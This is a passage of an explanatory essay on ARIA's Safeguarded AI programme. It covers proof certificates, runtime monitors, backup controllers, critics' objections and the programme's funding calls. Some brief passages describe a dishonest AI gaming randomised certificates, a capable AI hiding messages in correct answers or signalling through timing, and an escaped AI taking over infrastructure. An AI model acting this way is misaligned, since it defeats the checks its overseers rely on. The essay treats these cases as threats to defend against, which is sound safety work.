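The choice of "do nothing" as the baseline is more troublesome. If nobody balances supply and demand on a grid, the power goes out. Most people harmed by a bad AI controller would then have been harmed anyway, so under the formula their harm would not count against the controller. A grid operator would need a more sensible baseline, such as the present control system. People have to get choices like this right before any proving begins. ARIA offered the formula only as an illustration, and in version 1.2 it pointed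 readers to research by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others on how to quantify harm.

Simple substitutes for harm are easier to write down, and engineers already use them, for example when they require a robot to stay a certain distance from people. They may stop working when a capable system searches for the best plan that satisfies them, because that plan may exploit the difference between the substitute and harm itself. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification for a powerful system may therefore have to be very accurate. They hope AI will help people find gaps in a specification by suggesting cases where two versions of it disagree.

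### Training, proof and checking

The next step is to train the system that will do the job. Most training rewards only performance, which may produce a network that is almost impossible to prove anything about. ARIA wanted to train for both performance and ease of proof. When the verifier found a situation where the system broke the specification, developers could add that situation to the training data. During training, they could also block any action that the verifier would reject. Smaller networks are generally easier to verify, so developers might also remove the parts of the network that matter least.

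Another AI then searches for a proof certificate, which can be much easier to check than to find. For example, finding two smaller numbers whose product is 8,633 takes quite a few attempts, but checking that 89 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. As with any formal proof, only the checker has to be trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough for a checker, and ARIA wanted its checker to be formally verified as well.

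A typical certificate would prove that if condition A holds now, the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies within a certain range, whatever the unknown parameters are. For a power grid, A might be that the frequency is normal at noon, and B that it is still normal at 12:05. Mathematicians have many techniques for proving statements like this, and each suits some systems better than others. ARIA wanted its certificate language to support as many of these techniques as possible, so that the AI would have the widest choice of arguments.

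The weaker certificates that ARIA allowed in version 1.2 are records of a long calculation that uses random numbers to estimate a probability. A dishonest or badly trained AI could repeat the calculation until it got a favourable answer, so ARIA proposed that the checker confirm that the random numbers came from a public source that the AI could not choose.

If the checker rejects a certificate, it returns an error message or an example of the failure, and the training continues. It may reject a safe system because the AI has failed to find a proof. Erring towards rejection is right for a safety measure, but a method that often rejects good systems will lose customers. If the checker accepts the certificate, people still decide whether to deploy the system, using the proved figures to weigh the benefits against the risks.

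### Monitoring and the backup controller

After deployment, software would keep comparing data from the system's sensors with the parts of the world model on which the proof depends. If the model assumes that a wind farm's output never falls by more than half in a minute, and the output falls by three quarters, the guarantee no longer applies and something else has to take over from the system.

Switching the system off may itself be dangerous, as it would be for a car on a motorway. The design therefore includes a backup controller that performs less well but that developers can prove safe in a wider range of situations. In one arrangement that ARIA considered, the black-box simplex architecture, a fast verifier checks before each action by the main system that the backup would still very probably be able to return everything to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time,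 the backup takes over immediately, because the previous check has already shown that it can very probably restore safety from that point.

This design requires checking only the next action, which avoids having to prove in advance that the main system behaves well in every possible situation. Such a proof may be impossibly difficult. But in every situation where the system operates, the verifier has to be fast enough to keep up and the backup has to be good enough.

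As another precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the permission to operate an expiry date. A guarantee for the next week is easier to prove than one for the next ten years, and the developers would have to renew it using an up-to-date model.

### The three claims under test

ARIA planned a demonstration in each technical area to answer the sceptical claim behind it.

| Technical area (2024 numbering) | The sceptical claim | What ARIA planned to demonstrate |
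|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | It is not possible to specify formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write and improve models and specifications of their own systems |
| TA2, machine learning | Even if it were possible, training an AI system that provably meets the specification would not be economically competitive. | A trained controller for an important and complex system, in simulation, with a verified bound on risk and better performance and resilience than uncertified alternatives |
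| TA3, applications | Even if developers could train such systems, nobody would really use them. | An organisation that keeps one running in production |

The tests get harder to pass by good presentation alone. Experts might like a modelling tool that turns out to have little use, but a company will not run its operations on a system that costs more and works less well. TA2's standard was also demanding, because the certified controller had to beat its rivals at both ordinary performance and coping with problems, though only in simulation.

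ARIA also looked for applications that scientists already understood well and could measure, where small errors did not quickly make predictions useless, and where an existing method provided a fair comparison. Lack of trust had to be a serious obstacle to using AI, and full automation had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Power grids, supply chains and aircraft control are plausible candidates.

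But the same choices limit what a success could prove. A safe grid controller would refute the claim that nobody can specify safety for any real system, without showing that anyone can do so for an AI that gives medical advice, runs a company or negotiates with people. ARIA nevertheless expected success in all three areas to reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". That is a much larger conclusion, and the wider objections to the approach mostly concern whether such successes would support it.

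### A worked example

An example shows what a certificate is and where it can go wrong. Suppose an AI controller handles disturbances on a grid, and engineers measure the size of a disturbance on a scale from 0, where it is over, to 8, where the grid fails. The disturbance starts at 1. At each step it rises by one with probability 0.2 or falls by one with probability 0.8. The specification requires the probability of failure to be below 1 in 10,000.

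The proof search comes up with this certificate, a kind of danger score for each level x:

```
V(x) = 4^(x − 8)
```

The score is 1 at level 8 and is never negative. It also has the useful property that it stays the same on average from one step to the next. The score is four times as large one level up, and a quarter as large one level down, so the expected score after one step is

```
0.2 × 4V(x) + 0.8 × V(x)/4 = 0.8V(x) + 0.2V(x) = V(x)
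```

The score starts at 4^−7, or 1/16,384. Its average never changes, so the average is still 1/16,384 when the disturbance has ended one way or the other. Every failure has a score of 1 and no outcome has a negative score, so the probability of failure is at most 1/16,384, or about 0.00006, which is within the limit.

The exact probability of failure, p, can also be calculated in this case. A disturbance that ends safely finishes with a score of 4^−8, or 1/65,536, so p + (1 − p)/65,536 = 4/65,536, which gives p = 3/65,535, or about 0.000046. The certificate overstates the risk by a third because it ignores the small score at level 0. This is a modest drawback, since a checker can confirm the proof from a few lines of arithmetic without simulating any disturbances.

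Mathematicians call a score that never rises on average a supermartingale. The certificate here was easy to find because the system has one variable and a simple rule. A real grid has so many variables that nobody can guess the formula. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), one of the papers ARIA cited, introduced a way of learning the controller and the certificate together. This method requires the score to fall on average by some minimum amount at each step until the system reaches its target, which proves both that the system probably avoids failure and that it reaches the target. The grid example meets this requirement if 4 is replaced with 3.9 in the formula. The score then falls by about 1.5% a step on average, and the bound becomes 0.000073, which still meets the limit.

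Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, went on to join several controllers with such certificates so that a system could complete a longer task. They also tightened the bound that each certificate gives, which is important when controllers are joined because the small risks of each stage add up. They tested a prototype in a simulated environment of nine rooms. ARIA wanted to use similar mathematics on systems of national importance, so much of the work in TA2 would have been scaling up these methods.

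### When the model is wrong

Suppose the engineers are wrong and the true chance of a rise is 0.3. The probability of failure is then about 0.0015, fifteen times the permitted limit. The proof contains no error, and the checker correctly confirmed that the score stays constant on average when the chance of a rise is 0.2. But when the chance is 0.3, the score grows by 37.5% a step on average, so the certificate does not apply. The system breaks the limit if the true chance of a rise exceeds about 0.22.

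The two kinds of uncertainty can lead to different decisions about the same controller. If the engineers are 95% sure that the chance of a rise is 0.2, and think there is a 5% possibility that it is 0.25, the average risk of failure is about 0.00006, so a purely Bayesian analysis approves the controller. But if the chance really is 0.25, the risk in every disturbance is 0.0003, three times the limit. If the engineers instead say only that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.25, the proof has to work for 0.25 too. No valid proof exists, so they have to improve the controller or collect better data.

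The cautious approach still depends on the range. A range of 0.2 to 0.25 gives no protection if the true value is 0.3, and a much wider range might make it impossible to approve any controller.

The runtime monitor would help. The model predicts about 20 rises in every 100 steps. If the true chance of a rise is 0.3, there will be about 30. A count that high would occur only about 1% of the time if the model were right, which is good reason for an alarm. Collecting 100 steps takes roughly 40 disturbances, and the chance that the grid has failed by then is about 6%. That risk is far lower than if the error were never noticed, but far higher than under the original guarantee. The monitor would give no warning if an event outside the model pushed the disturbance straight from 1 to 8.

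A backup controller helps more. Suppose it is expensive to run but reduces the chance of a rise to 0.1. Its probability of failure is about 0.00002 if it starts from level 3 and about 0.00015, which is over the limit, if it starts from level 4. It therefore has to take over at level 3 and stay in control until the disturbance ends. The guarantee holds even if the estimate for the main controller is seriously wrong. If the main controller's true chance of a rise is 0.3, only about 11% of disturbances reach level 3, and the total risk is about two in a million.

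The design may exceed the risk limit if the backup's risk is misjudged. A storm that makes the main controller worse will probably make the backup worse too. If the backup's chance of a rise becomes 0.2, the total risk is about 0.00011, slightly above the limit. So the design works best when the backup is simple enough for people to understand very well and fails for different reasons than the main system.

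Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then people should believe the system will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in a thousand and 100 steps, that is about 90%. To guarantee a chance of failure of at most 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps, people would need to be confident that the model goes wrong no more than about once in a million steps, even with a perfect proof.

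Most of the evidence for such a figure would still have to come from testing, in this case by comparing the model with the real world. But scientists can examine a written model one assumption at a time and use it again for the next system. Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage if the assumptions are few enough for people to check, as they may be for a grid.

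## Objections to guaranteed safety and the replies

Dalrymple and colleagues published their position paper in May 2024. By August, Andrew Dickson had published a detailed rebuttal, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that nobody would soon obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, least of all for the most important threats. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, made a similar case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He had attended the workshop that produced the position paper and declined an offer to be a co-author. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She claimed that the approach deserved serious investment, not that it would definitely work.

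### How much a guarantee promises

Dickson took the proposal to be a proof that effectively reduces the failure rate to zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected, in a comment on the essay, that the specification can itself allow some probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues do define guaranteed safe AI more broadly than Dickson suggests. A system qualifies if a world model, a specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee, and each of the three can be weak or strong. They rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

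| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | An AI that generates models, which people test against known ones | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | Standard tests |
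| 3 | Models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests and the best automated evaluations |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
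| 6 | | Hand-written rules for safety in general | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | An endless search that tries the likely trouble spots first |
| 8 | | | A search that also shows how much remains uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | A proved limit, with a proof short enough for people to check |

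Developers can mix levels, for instance by modelling a sensor very strictly and the people around it loosely. The 2024 workflow, in which experts review what AI assistants write, corresponds roughly to level 3 for the model and level 5 for the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The looser certificates that ARIA accepted in version 1.2 of its thesis, at level 6 or 7, do not meet that standard.

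The scale lets supporters switch to a weaker claim when critics challenge a stronger one. That is legitimate as long as they also give up the conclusions that only the stronger claim supports.

### Modelling the world

Dickson's best evidence comes from projects that already use formal verification. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software on the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The proofs covered the program but not the physical landing, or even a possible transistor fault in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. Self-driving cars have attracted millions of dollars of investment, but formal methods verify only properties of the car's approximate model of the road,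 and no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

Living things are harder to model. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do is to simulate it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google scientists took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

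Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. Suppose a model gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for the temperature in a machine. If the temperature does stay below 50 and the machine is safe at every temperature below 50, the proof holds. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen along with some things that can't. It doesn't need complete data about starting conditions, because it can leave them open. For the virus, she would ask only whether it can get into a human cell, which means checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius.

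She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss some dangers because, as Dickson mentions, someone could use gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell. Still, the test shows that he greatly overestimated the work by assuming that safety requires exact prediction. The remaining disagreement is about whether an over-approximation can be narrow enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that it can "risible", and a commenter raised the same difficulty with Dalrymple in 2022.

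Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more boldly, that the most worrying scenarios assume an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for that should be predictable enough to model. This doesn't seem to follow, because an AI system might succeed by adjusting its plan as events unfold, without ever having a model that people could read.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the method moves the problem from the AI system to the world model without solving it. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. His objection applies to any guarantee about the physical world, however modest, because every such proof depends on a model. In the power grid example, one wrong probability was enough to break the limit. The objection also applies to ARIA's current plans, because in its 2026 *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* ARIA still hopes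 for quantitative guarantees for systems that control physical equipment.

He approves of monitoring a system while it runs, but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but the design is consistent, because the monitor checks the assumptions the proof depends on.

### Writing down what people want

Even with a good model, the specification may be wrong. Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on the field, points out in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) that a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. Making it fit means formalising intent, or turning what people want into a formal statement that captures it. Any guarantee depends on this, but it's much easier for a sorting program than for an AI that gives advice.

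Dalrymple and colleagues concede that safety specifications are hard to write. A rule against harmful advice from a chatbot needs a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful needs a reliable way of reading its beliefs, which is difficult for an opaque network. Learning the specification from people's behaviour is also difficult, because many different sets of preferences can fit even unlimited data.

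The defenders' most useful reply is to specify something different. Engineers can't formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but they can require that a self-driving car never hit one. When an AI system translates a program from one language to another, the old program provides much of the specification, because the new one has to behave the same way. Ammann adds that it is often enough to specify the conditions a system must avoid and deal with performance separately. These replies work where the danger is a physical condition, such as the wrong frequency on a power grid. They don't help much with persuasion or misinformation, where, as Dickson notes, even a genuine photograph can mislead people in the wrong context.

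AI could also write the specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues describe training one AI model to translate mathematical texts into formal statements and another to prove them. The developers count a translation as correct, and train on it, if the second model proves the statement and it is as useful in other proofs as the original was. This method suits mathematics because a mistranslated theorem will often be false or useless. But a mistranslated safety requirement may be easier to prove than the right one, as with the heater program that always returned 0.

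People therefore have to review the translation. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), AI can help produce formal evidence, but people must be able to inspect that evidence independently. This could be slow. One commenter on the debate who had worked in cryptography recalled that researchers in that field took decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler than those in these proposals.

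In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors on the position paper, suggested designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. The lock became the test case, and readers soon asked what counts as picking. One of them imagined a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts, which could count as either a pick or a key.

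Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that the idea would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has verified such a lock design, allowing at least a thousand different keys, and made at least three copies of it. Otherwise, the design is published in advance and experts have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail.

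Goldhaber later put his chances of winning the bet below 10%, when he needed about 9% to break even. He had expected at least one project linking proofs to physical objects to start within six months, and none had. If he loses because nobody tried, the result will show little about whether a lock of this kind is possible.

### Large networks and open-ended tasks

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern model has billions of them. Hatfield-Dodds considers proofs about even a small model of this kind out of reach. An exchange below Goldhaber and Omohundro's post explains one reason. A verifier can try to work out the limits of a network's behaviour by tracking the range in which each quantity must lie. If x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it concludes that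 the answer is between −1 and 1. In a large network these errors grow until the range is too wide to rule anything out. The verifier can reduce them by tracking how the quantities depend on one another, but the time needed to track every dependency grows exponentially.

Dougherty, who supports formal methods, reached the same verdict. He cites a 2024 paper in which Gross and colleagues proved properties of toy transformers, tiny versions of the networks behind chatbots. The computation needed for the proofs grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much. He now calls proving things about learned networks a "nonstarter".

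But this objection succeeds only against a version of the plan that its leading supporters don't defend. Ammann largely agrees with it. Omohundro would let a large model run any computation, then require it to produce a simpler program or control policy together with a proof. If it cannot provide the proof, he says, it should not act where there is danger. Ammann adds that the formal world model might contain small neural networks but nothing close to a large AI model in size. This is narrower than the 2024 thesis, which called for a modelling language that could also describe large language models.

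The drawback is that the approach applies to fewer tasks. Ammann recommends it for the same well-understood fields that ARIA had in mind in 2024, but does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

Even on a narrow task, a very capable AI system could hide a message or a harmful side effect inside a correct answer. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof, showing that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter noted that the system might still send signals through the time or energy it takes to answer.

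Hatfield-Dodds finds it frustrating that supporters talk about closed, well-understood fields when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the need for guarantees on near-future AI when asked why it matters. Ammann replies that the same workflow could produce many narrow applications, which together would cover a lot. Another commenter asked for an estimate of the share of economically valuable work they would cover. Without one, it is hard to judge ARIA's 2024 claim that success in its demonstrations would open a path to safe transformative AI.

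### Whether the work will be in time

Ammann aims the approach at AI systems capable enough that talking to them directly may be unsafe, because they could manipulate people or copy themselves elsewhere, but not capable enough to discover new physics by computation alone and exploit it. The tools have to be ready before AI passes through that range of ability.

Dickson accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but in 2024 he saw little evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification, which he considers harder. He argues that AI at the level of a human expert would not be enough, because experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems, and that superintelligence would come too late.

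The supporters' optimism about proofs looks justified. Ammann reported in early 2025 that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream (Willison, 2025). Willison also pointed to a JetBrains study in which an AI model had promising results with three verification languages. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI prover need not be dangerous, since developers could train it only on mathematics and computer science and allow it only to add checked facts to a library.

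There is less evidence on modelling. Ammann cites an early system called WorldCoder, in which an AI writes a model of its surroundings as a program, and expects modelling assistants to follow the same path as coding assistants. Dickson's argument about expert hours is weaker than it looks, because a thousand copies of an expert-level system, working round the clock at human speed, would put in a million hours in six weeks. His argument is more convincing where measurements are missing, because extra thinking is no substitute for mapping a brain or recording how often a power line fails in a storm.

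One commenter on *Provably Safe AI* accepted that AI would automate much of the work, but still expected the full plan to take at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The commenter argued that programmers would have to change their habits and owners would have to replace physical infrastructure.

In response, Goldhaber and Omohundro propose preparing for future tools instead of building much with today's, because an AI system might soon produce in an afternoon what now takes a team a year. They described a hopeful scenario in which a model for writing verified software spread widely in 2025 and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappeared. That has not happened. But delay harms only the plan to contain powerful AI, since a verified grid controller would be useful whenever it arrived.

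### Whether cheaper AI would win

A developer who skips verification saves time and money. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit, verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Another critic, replying to Omohundro, thought that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous application would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Hatfield-Dodds also rejects restricting AI to tools that only answer questions, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and automatically carrying out the answer.

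Ammann replies that developers can spread the cost by using the same world model and specification for one AI system after another. That may narrow the gap, but not for the first system. Dalrymple's stag hunt is a second reply, but it works only if rivals fear an accident enough and trust each other enough to choose the safe route. Proof certificates are meant to build that trust. Ammann points out that a developer could let rivals check them without revealing commercial or military secrets, which is harder to arrange with test results.

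Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. A person using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check. He concludes that certificates for physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, and agrees that people would also have to be sure nobody had tampered with the hardware. Every guarantee has this weakness, but it is far less serious for a company checking its own grid controller than for two countries checking each other's AI.

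Verified infrastructure avoids the race altogether, because its owner benefits even if no rival does the same. If engineers prove that the software running a power grid has no exploitable bugs, the grid is harder to attack whichever AI the attacker uses. Dougherty builds his case on this, arguing that an AI system that had escaped its developers' control would have more trouble taking over if people had hardened the grid beyond what ordinary threats justify. He treats proof as one layer of protection among several and says that earlier position papers caused problems by taking the opposite view. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly lists formal verification as one kind of evidence for safety, alongside others such as expert judgement.

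Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. Some readers of Ammann's reply thought he had set the boundary in the wrong place. One argued that a well-behaved AI system offers little protection if a hostile state can steal a copy and use it for its own ends, and that leading AI companies were nowhere near secure enough to prevent this.

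## The funding calls, 2024 to mid-2025

ARIA committed itself before most of these objections appeared. It opened its first call for proposals on 11 April 2024, a month before Dalrymple and colleagues published their position paper. By February 2025 it had opened three more, and the four calls offered a total of £26.5 million. They covered two of the three technical areas in the 2024 numbering, TA1 (scaffolding, which ARIA had by then split into four parts) and TA3 (applications).

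| Call (2024 numbering) | Opened | Sum | What ARIA wanted | Teams | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1, theory | 11 April 2024 | Up to £3.5m | Mathematics for a common language of world models, specifications and proof certificates | 10–16 expected, 22 funded | To September 2025 |
| TA3, applications, phase 1 | 7 August 2024 | £5.4m | Requirements, data and test problems from industries where AI is still too unreliable to use widely | About 10 expected, 9 funded | To March 2026 |
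| TA1.4, sociotechnical integration, phase 1 | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m | Ways for society to set acceptable risks and govern the technology | 2–6 expected, 6 funded | Up to 18 months |
| TA1.2, backend, and TA1.3, human-computer interface | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | Software that implements the theory, and the tools through which people use it | 3–6 expected | 27 and 30 months |

The numbers of theory and sociotechnical teams come from lists that ARIA published, and the number of applications teams comes from the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. ARIA had planned to launch the machine-learning call (TA2) third but launched it last, in 2025, and cancelled the £18 million award that November.

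### The order of the calls

ARIA began with the theory because most of the thesis depended on it. If mathematicians could not define a common language, nobody could build the software for it or train AI systems to use it, and ARIA could find this out after spending about 6% of the budget. But ARIA opened the £14.2 million software call a month before it was due to decide whether the theory projects deserved a second phase. Waiting would have put less money at risk, but the interface teams needed 30 months, and with a start in June 2025 they would finish just as the programme ended.

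The applications call came second so that the needs of industry could shape the tools, as respondents to the first thesis had urged. ARIA wanted product developers, who would work out what customers in one field needed, and organisations in that field, such as a network operator, which would give the developers information and feedback. The developers would write models and specifications by hand and arrange them as a "curriculum" of test problems, from simple to complex, which would serve as benchmarks for the whole programme. In the thesis, ARIA had described five sizes of problem: almost trivial, solvable but tricky, already of practical interest, at the limit of present methods, and large enough to transform the field. The University of Oxford's SAGEflex team, for example, set out to write safety specifications and a graded set of problems for AI that coordinates electric vehicles, heat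 pumps and home batteries on the British grid.

This was a sensible idea, but the call opened in August 2024, three months later than planned. The teams were to start in November or December, which gave them at most four months before ARIA's March 2025 decision on the theory's second phase. They could influence that phase much more than the first.

### Small grants for the theory

ARIA wanted its theorists to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the new language, which the other teams would use as a reference. At best, it hoped for an effect like that of the relational model, the 1970 theory by the computer scientist Edgar Codd on which most business databases rest. It asked each applicant to pick one problem that the best route to the language, whatever it was, might well require someone to solve, rather than to submit a complete plan. ARIA considered it part of the difficulty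 that specialists in different kinds of mathematical modelling often do not know one another's concepts. It planned to wait until the second phase to choose one lead author, because it expected the best candidate to emerge during the first.

Applicants had to state in advance what would count as success. ARIA explained that this meant writing down the theorems that would be the main result of a paper if the project worked. Applicants also had to explain how the work differed from what they would have done without ARIA, and to compare two or three approaches to the problem, though they did not have to claim that theirs was best. ARIA thought an ideal answer might reject one of three variations, leave two open, and give the questions that would decide between them.

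In the thesis, ARIA said it would hold each initial hypothesis "lightly" and that a team might reasonably switch to another problem every quarter or even every month. Researchers had to discuss a switch with the programme director, and probably with other teams. This flexibility suits theoretical work, where a researcher may discover after eight weeks that the question was badly posed. A fixed list of deliverables would therefore have been a poor way to judge the projects.

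ARIA planned to survey all the programme's Creators confidentially twice a year. It wanted to know whether others were using a team's results, whether the team was using theirs, how well it collaborated, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about the work. ARIA described these measures as an attempt to approximate each team's Shapley value, a game theory term for the average amount a member adds to a group across every order in which the members could have joined.

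Suppose that a finished language is worth 12. It needs a theory of time, which only team C can supply, and a theory of uncertainty, which either A or B can supply. Team C adds 12 in the four of the six possible joining orders where it isn't first, so its Shapley value is 8. A adds 12 only in the order C, A, B, so its value is 2, and B's is the same. A team that duplicates another's work therefore scores low, though not zero. If A and B each had only an even chance of success, the group's expected value would be 9, and A and B would together account for 4 of it, because each might succeed where the other failed.

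A survey can only collect opinions about this. It probably rewards useful colleagues fairly well, but a team with an important idea that the others did not yet understand would likely do badly.

ARIA funded more teams than the 10 to 16 it had expected. An even split of £3.5 million among the 22 projects on its list would be about £159,000 each, compared with £219,000 to £350,000 for 10 to 16 awards. The list may include a few teams that joined in the second phase. In a later version, ARIA marks 15 of the projects as active and 7 as closed, which suggests that most continued beyond the first phase.

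### Larger awards for the software

The software call offered much more money, but for a system that nobody could yet describe in full. ARIA wanted it to store world models and specifications, track every change to them, and check several kinds of proof. Its interfaces would help people who are not mathematicians write and review the models and specifications. The theory that the software would implement was unfinished, so the winners' first job was to draw up the requirements with the theorists.

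ARIA told applicants that it did not expect a complete technical design, since nobody had written the requirements. It would look at their track record, their ways of thinking and perhaps some ideas for prototypes, according to its *Funding opportunities*. The project plan would mostly show which staff were available. This is closer to hiring a team than buying a product, and it favours organisations that have already delivered similar work.

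As a safeguard, ARIA would decide after 12 months whether each project should continue. It would judge the backend teams on how well they had defined the requirements, and the interface teams on a small set of working designs. For projects starting in June 2025, the decision would fall in mid-2026, but the theorists had until September 2026 to finish defining the language, so ARIA would have to rely on drafts.

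### The social questions

For TA1.4, ARIA wanted economists, lawyers, political scientists and other social scientists to study how people should control the technology. Topics included how to help groups deliberate about a specification and how to reach a bargain when their goals cannot be reconciled. ARIA also asked how to spread the gains from automation and protect people who lose their jobs.

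A more technical topic was societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A regulator might accept an accident that kills one person once in a thousand years, but accept one that kills a hundred people only once in a million years. The gatekeeper formula of 2024 treats these two accidents alike because it has a single limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of harm to anyone. A curve would be an improvement.

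ARIA judged these projects by their ability to shape how developers design and use the systems, during the programme and after it. It would accept mathematical theories, algorithms, decision-making rules that an organisation could adopt in its bylaws, or philosophical insights. Teams could also offer to test the governance of whichever body won the machine-learning award. ARIA left research on the technology's actual effects on society to a later call, since there was nothing to evaluate yet.

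### How ARIA chose

All four calls had a single stage and used the same six criteria. A project should be "worth shooting for" by contributing something unique to the programme's goals. It should differ from work under way elsewhere, be well defined, and deal with its ethical and legal risks. The team should know the problem deeply and be intrinsically motivated, and the work should benefit the UK. ARIA expected proposals to "spike", meaning they would be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. Applications in the later calls were short, mostly four pages.

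In the theory call, the last criterion applied only to applicants from abroad, and three of the 22 projects had leaders at universities in Tallinn and Pisa. ARIA was stricter in the later calls and required the vast majority of applicants to do more than half of the work in the UK.

Experts inside and outside ARIA reviewed the proposals to inform the decision, but the programme director selected the projects and had to justify the choices internally. The director considered the portfolio as a whole, so a strong proposal could be rejected because it overlapped with another or did not fit. The director and the reviewers had to stand aside wherever they had a conflict of interest.

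Those rules do not cover a shared outlook. Alessandro Abate, Amar Hadzihasanovic, Sam Staton and Fabio Zanasi all led theory projects, and all had co-written papers that ARIA cited in the thesis. A director who had read the field carefully would know its best people, and they would be likely to apply, so this is no sign of favouritism. But the overlap suggests that the selection was a poor test of the thesis, because the applicants and the person choosing among them had largely accepted it already.

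### Who owns the results

ARIA usually leaves intellectual property with the teams, but in this programme the rules depended on the technical area.

| Technical area (2024 numbering) | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Open by default: free licences for publications and software, and a promise not to use patents aggressively | To help ideas spread, and to let rivals check one another's AI systems with shared tools |
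| TA2, machine learning | Secrecy by default: a secure site, non-disclosure agreements and trade secrets, with a review before any release | The methods could make AI easier to misuse |
| TA3, applications | The teams own what they make | ARIA's usual terms |

ARIA required software in TA1.1, TA1.2 and TA1.3 to carry two open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2, so that users could choose either. Anyone can therefore build a product on the tools without paying. That rules out a common way of making money from software, but a company can still sell services, or products in TA3. ARIA asked the applications teams to license their data for research within TA1 and TA2. To reassure companies, ARIA agreed with each team what it could share, and nobody could pass that information outside the programme without permission.

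### How the sums add up to £59 million

The four calls account for less than half of the budget. The rest was mostly for second phases and the machine-learning work.

| Technical area (2024 numbering) | First phase (£m) | Planned second phase (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1, theory | 3.5 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3, software | 14.2 | – | 14.2 |
| TA1.4, sociotechnical integration | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
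| TA2, machine learning | 1.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| TA3, applications | 5.4 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| **Total** | **27.5** | **29.3** | **56.8** |

This leaves £2.2 million, about 4% of the £59 million, which may have been for workshops, running costs or a reserve. The remainder is £2.4 million if the second phase of TA3 was worth £8.2 million, a figure ARIA also gave in the same call. These are planned sums, and actual spending was very different.

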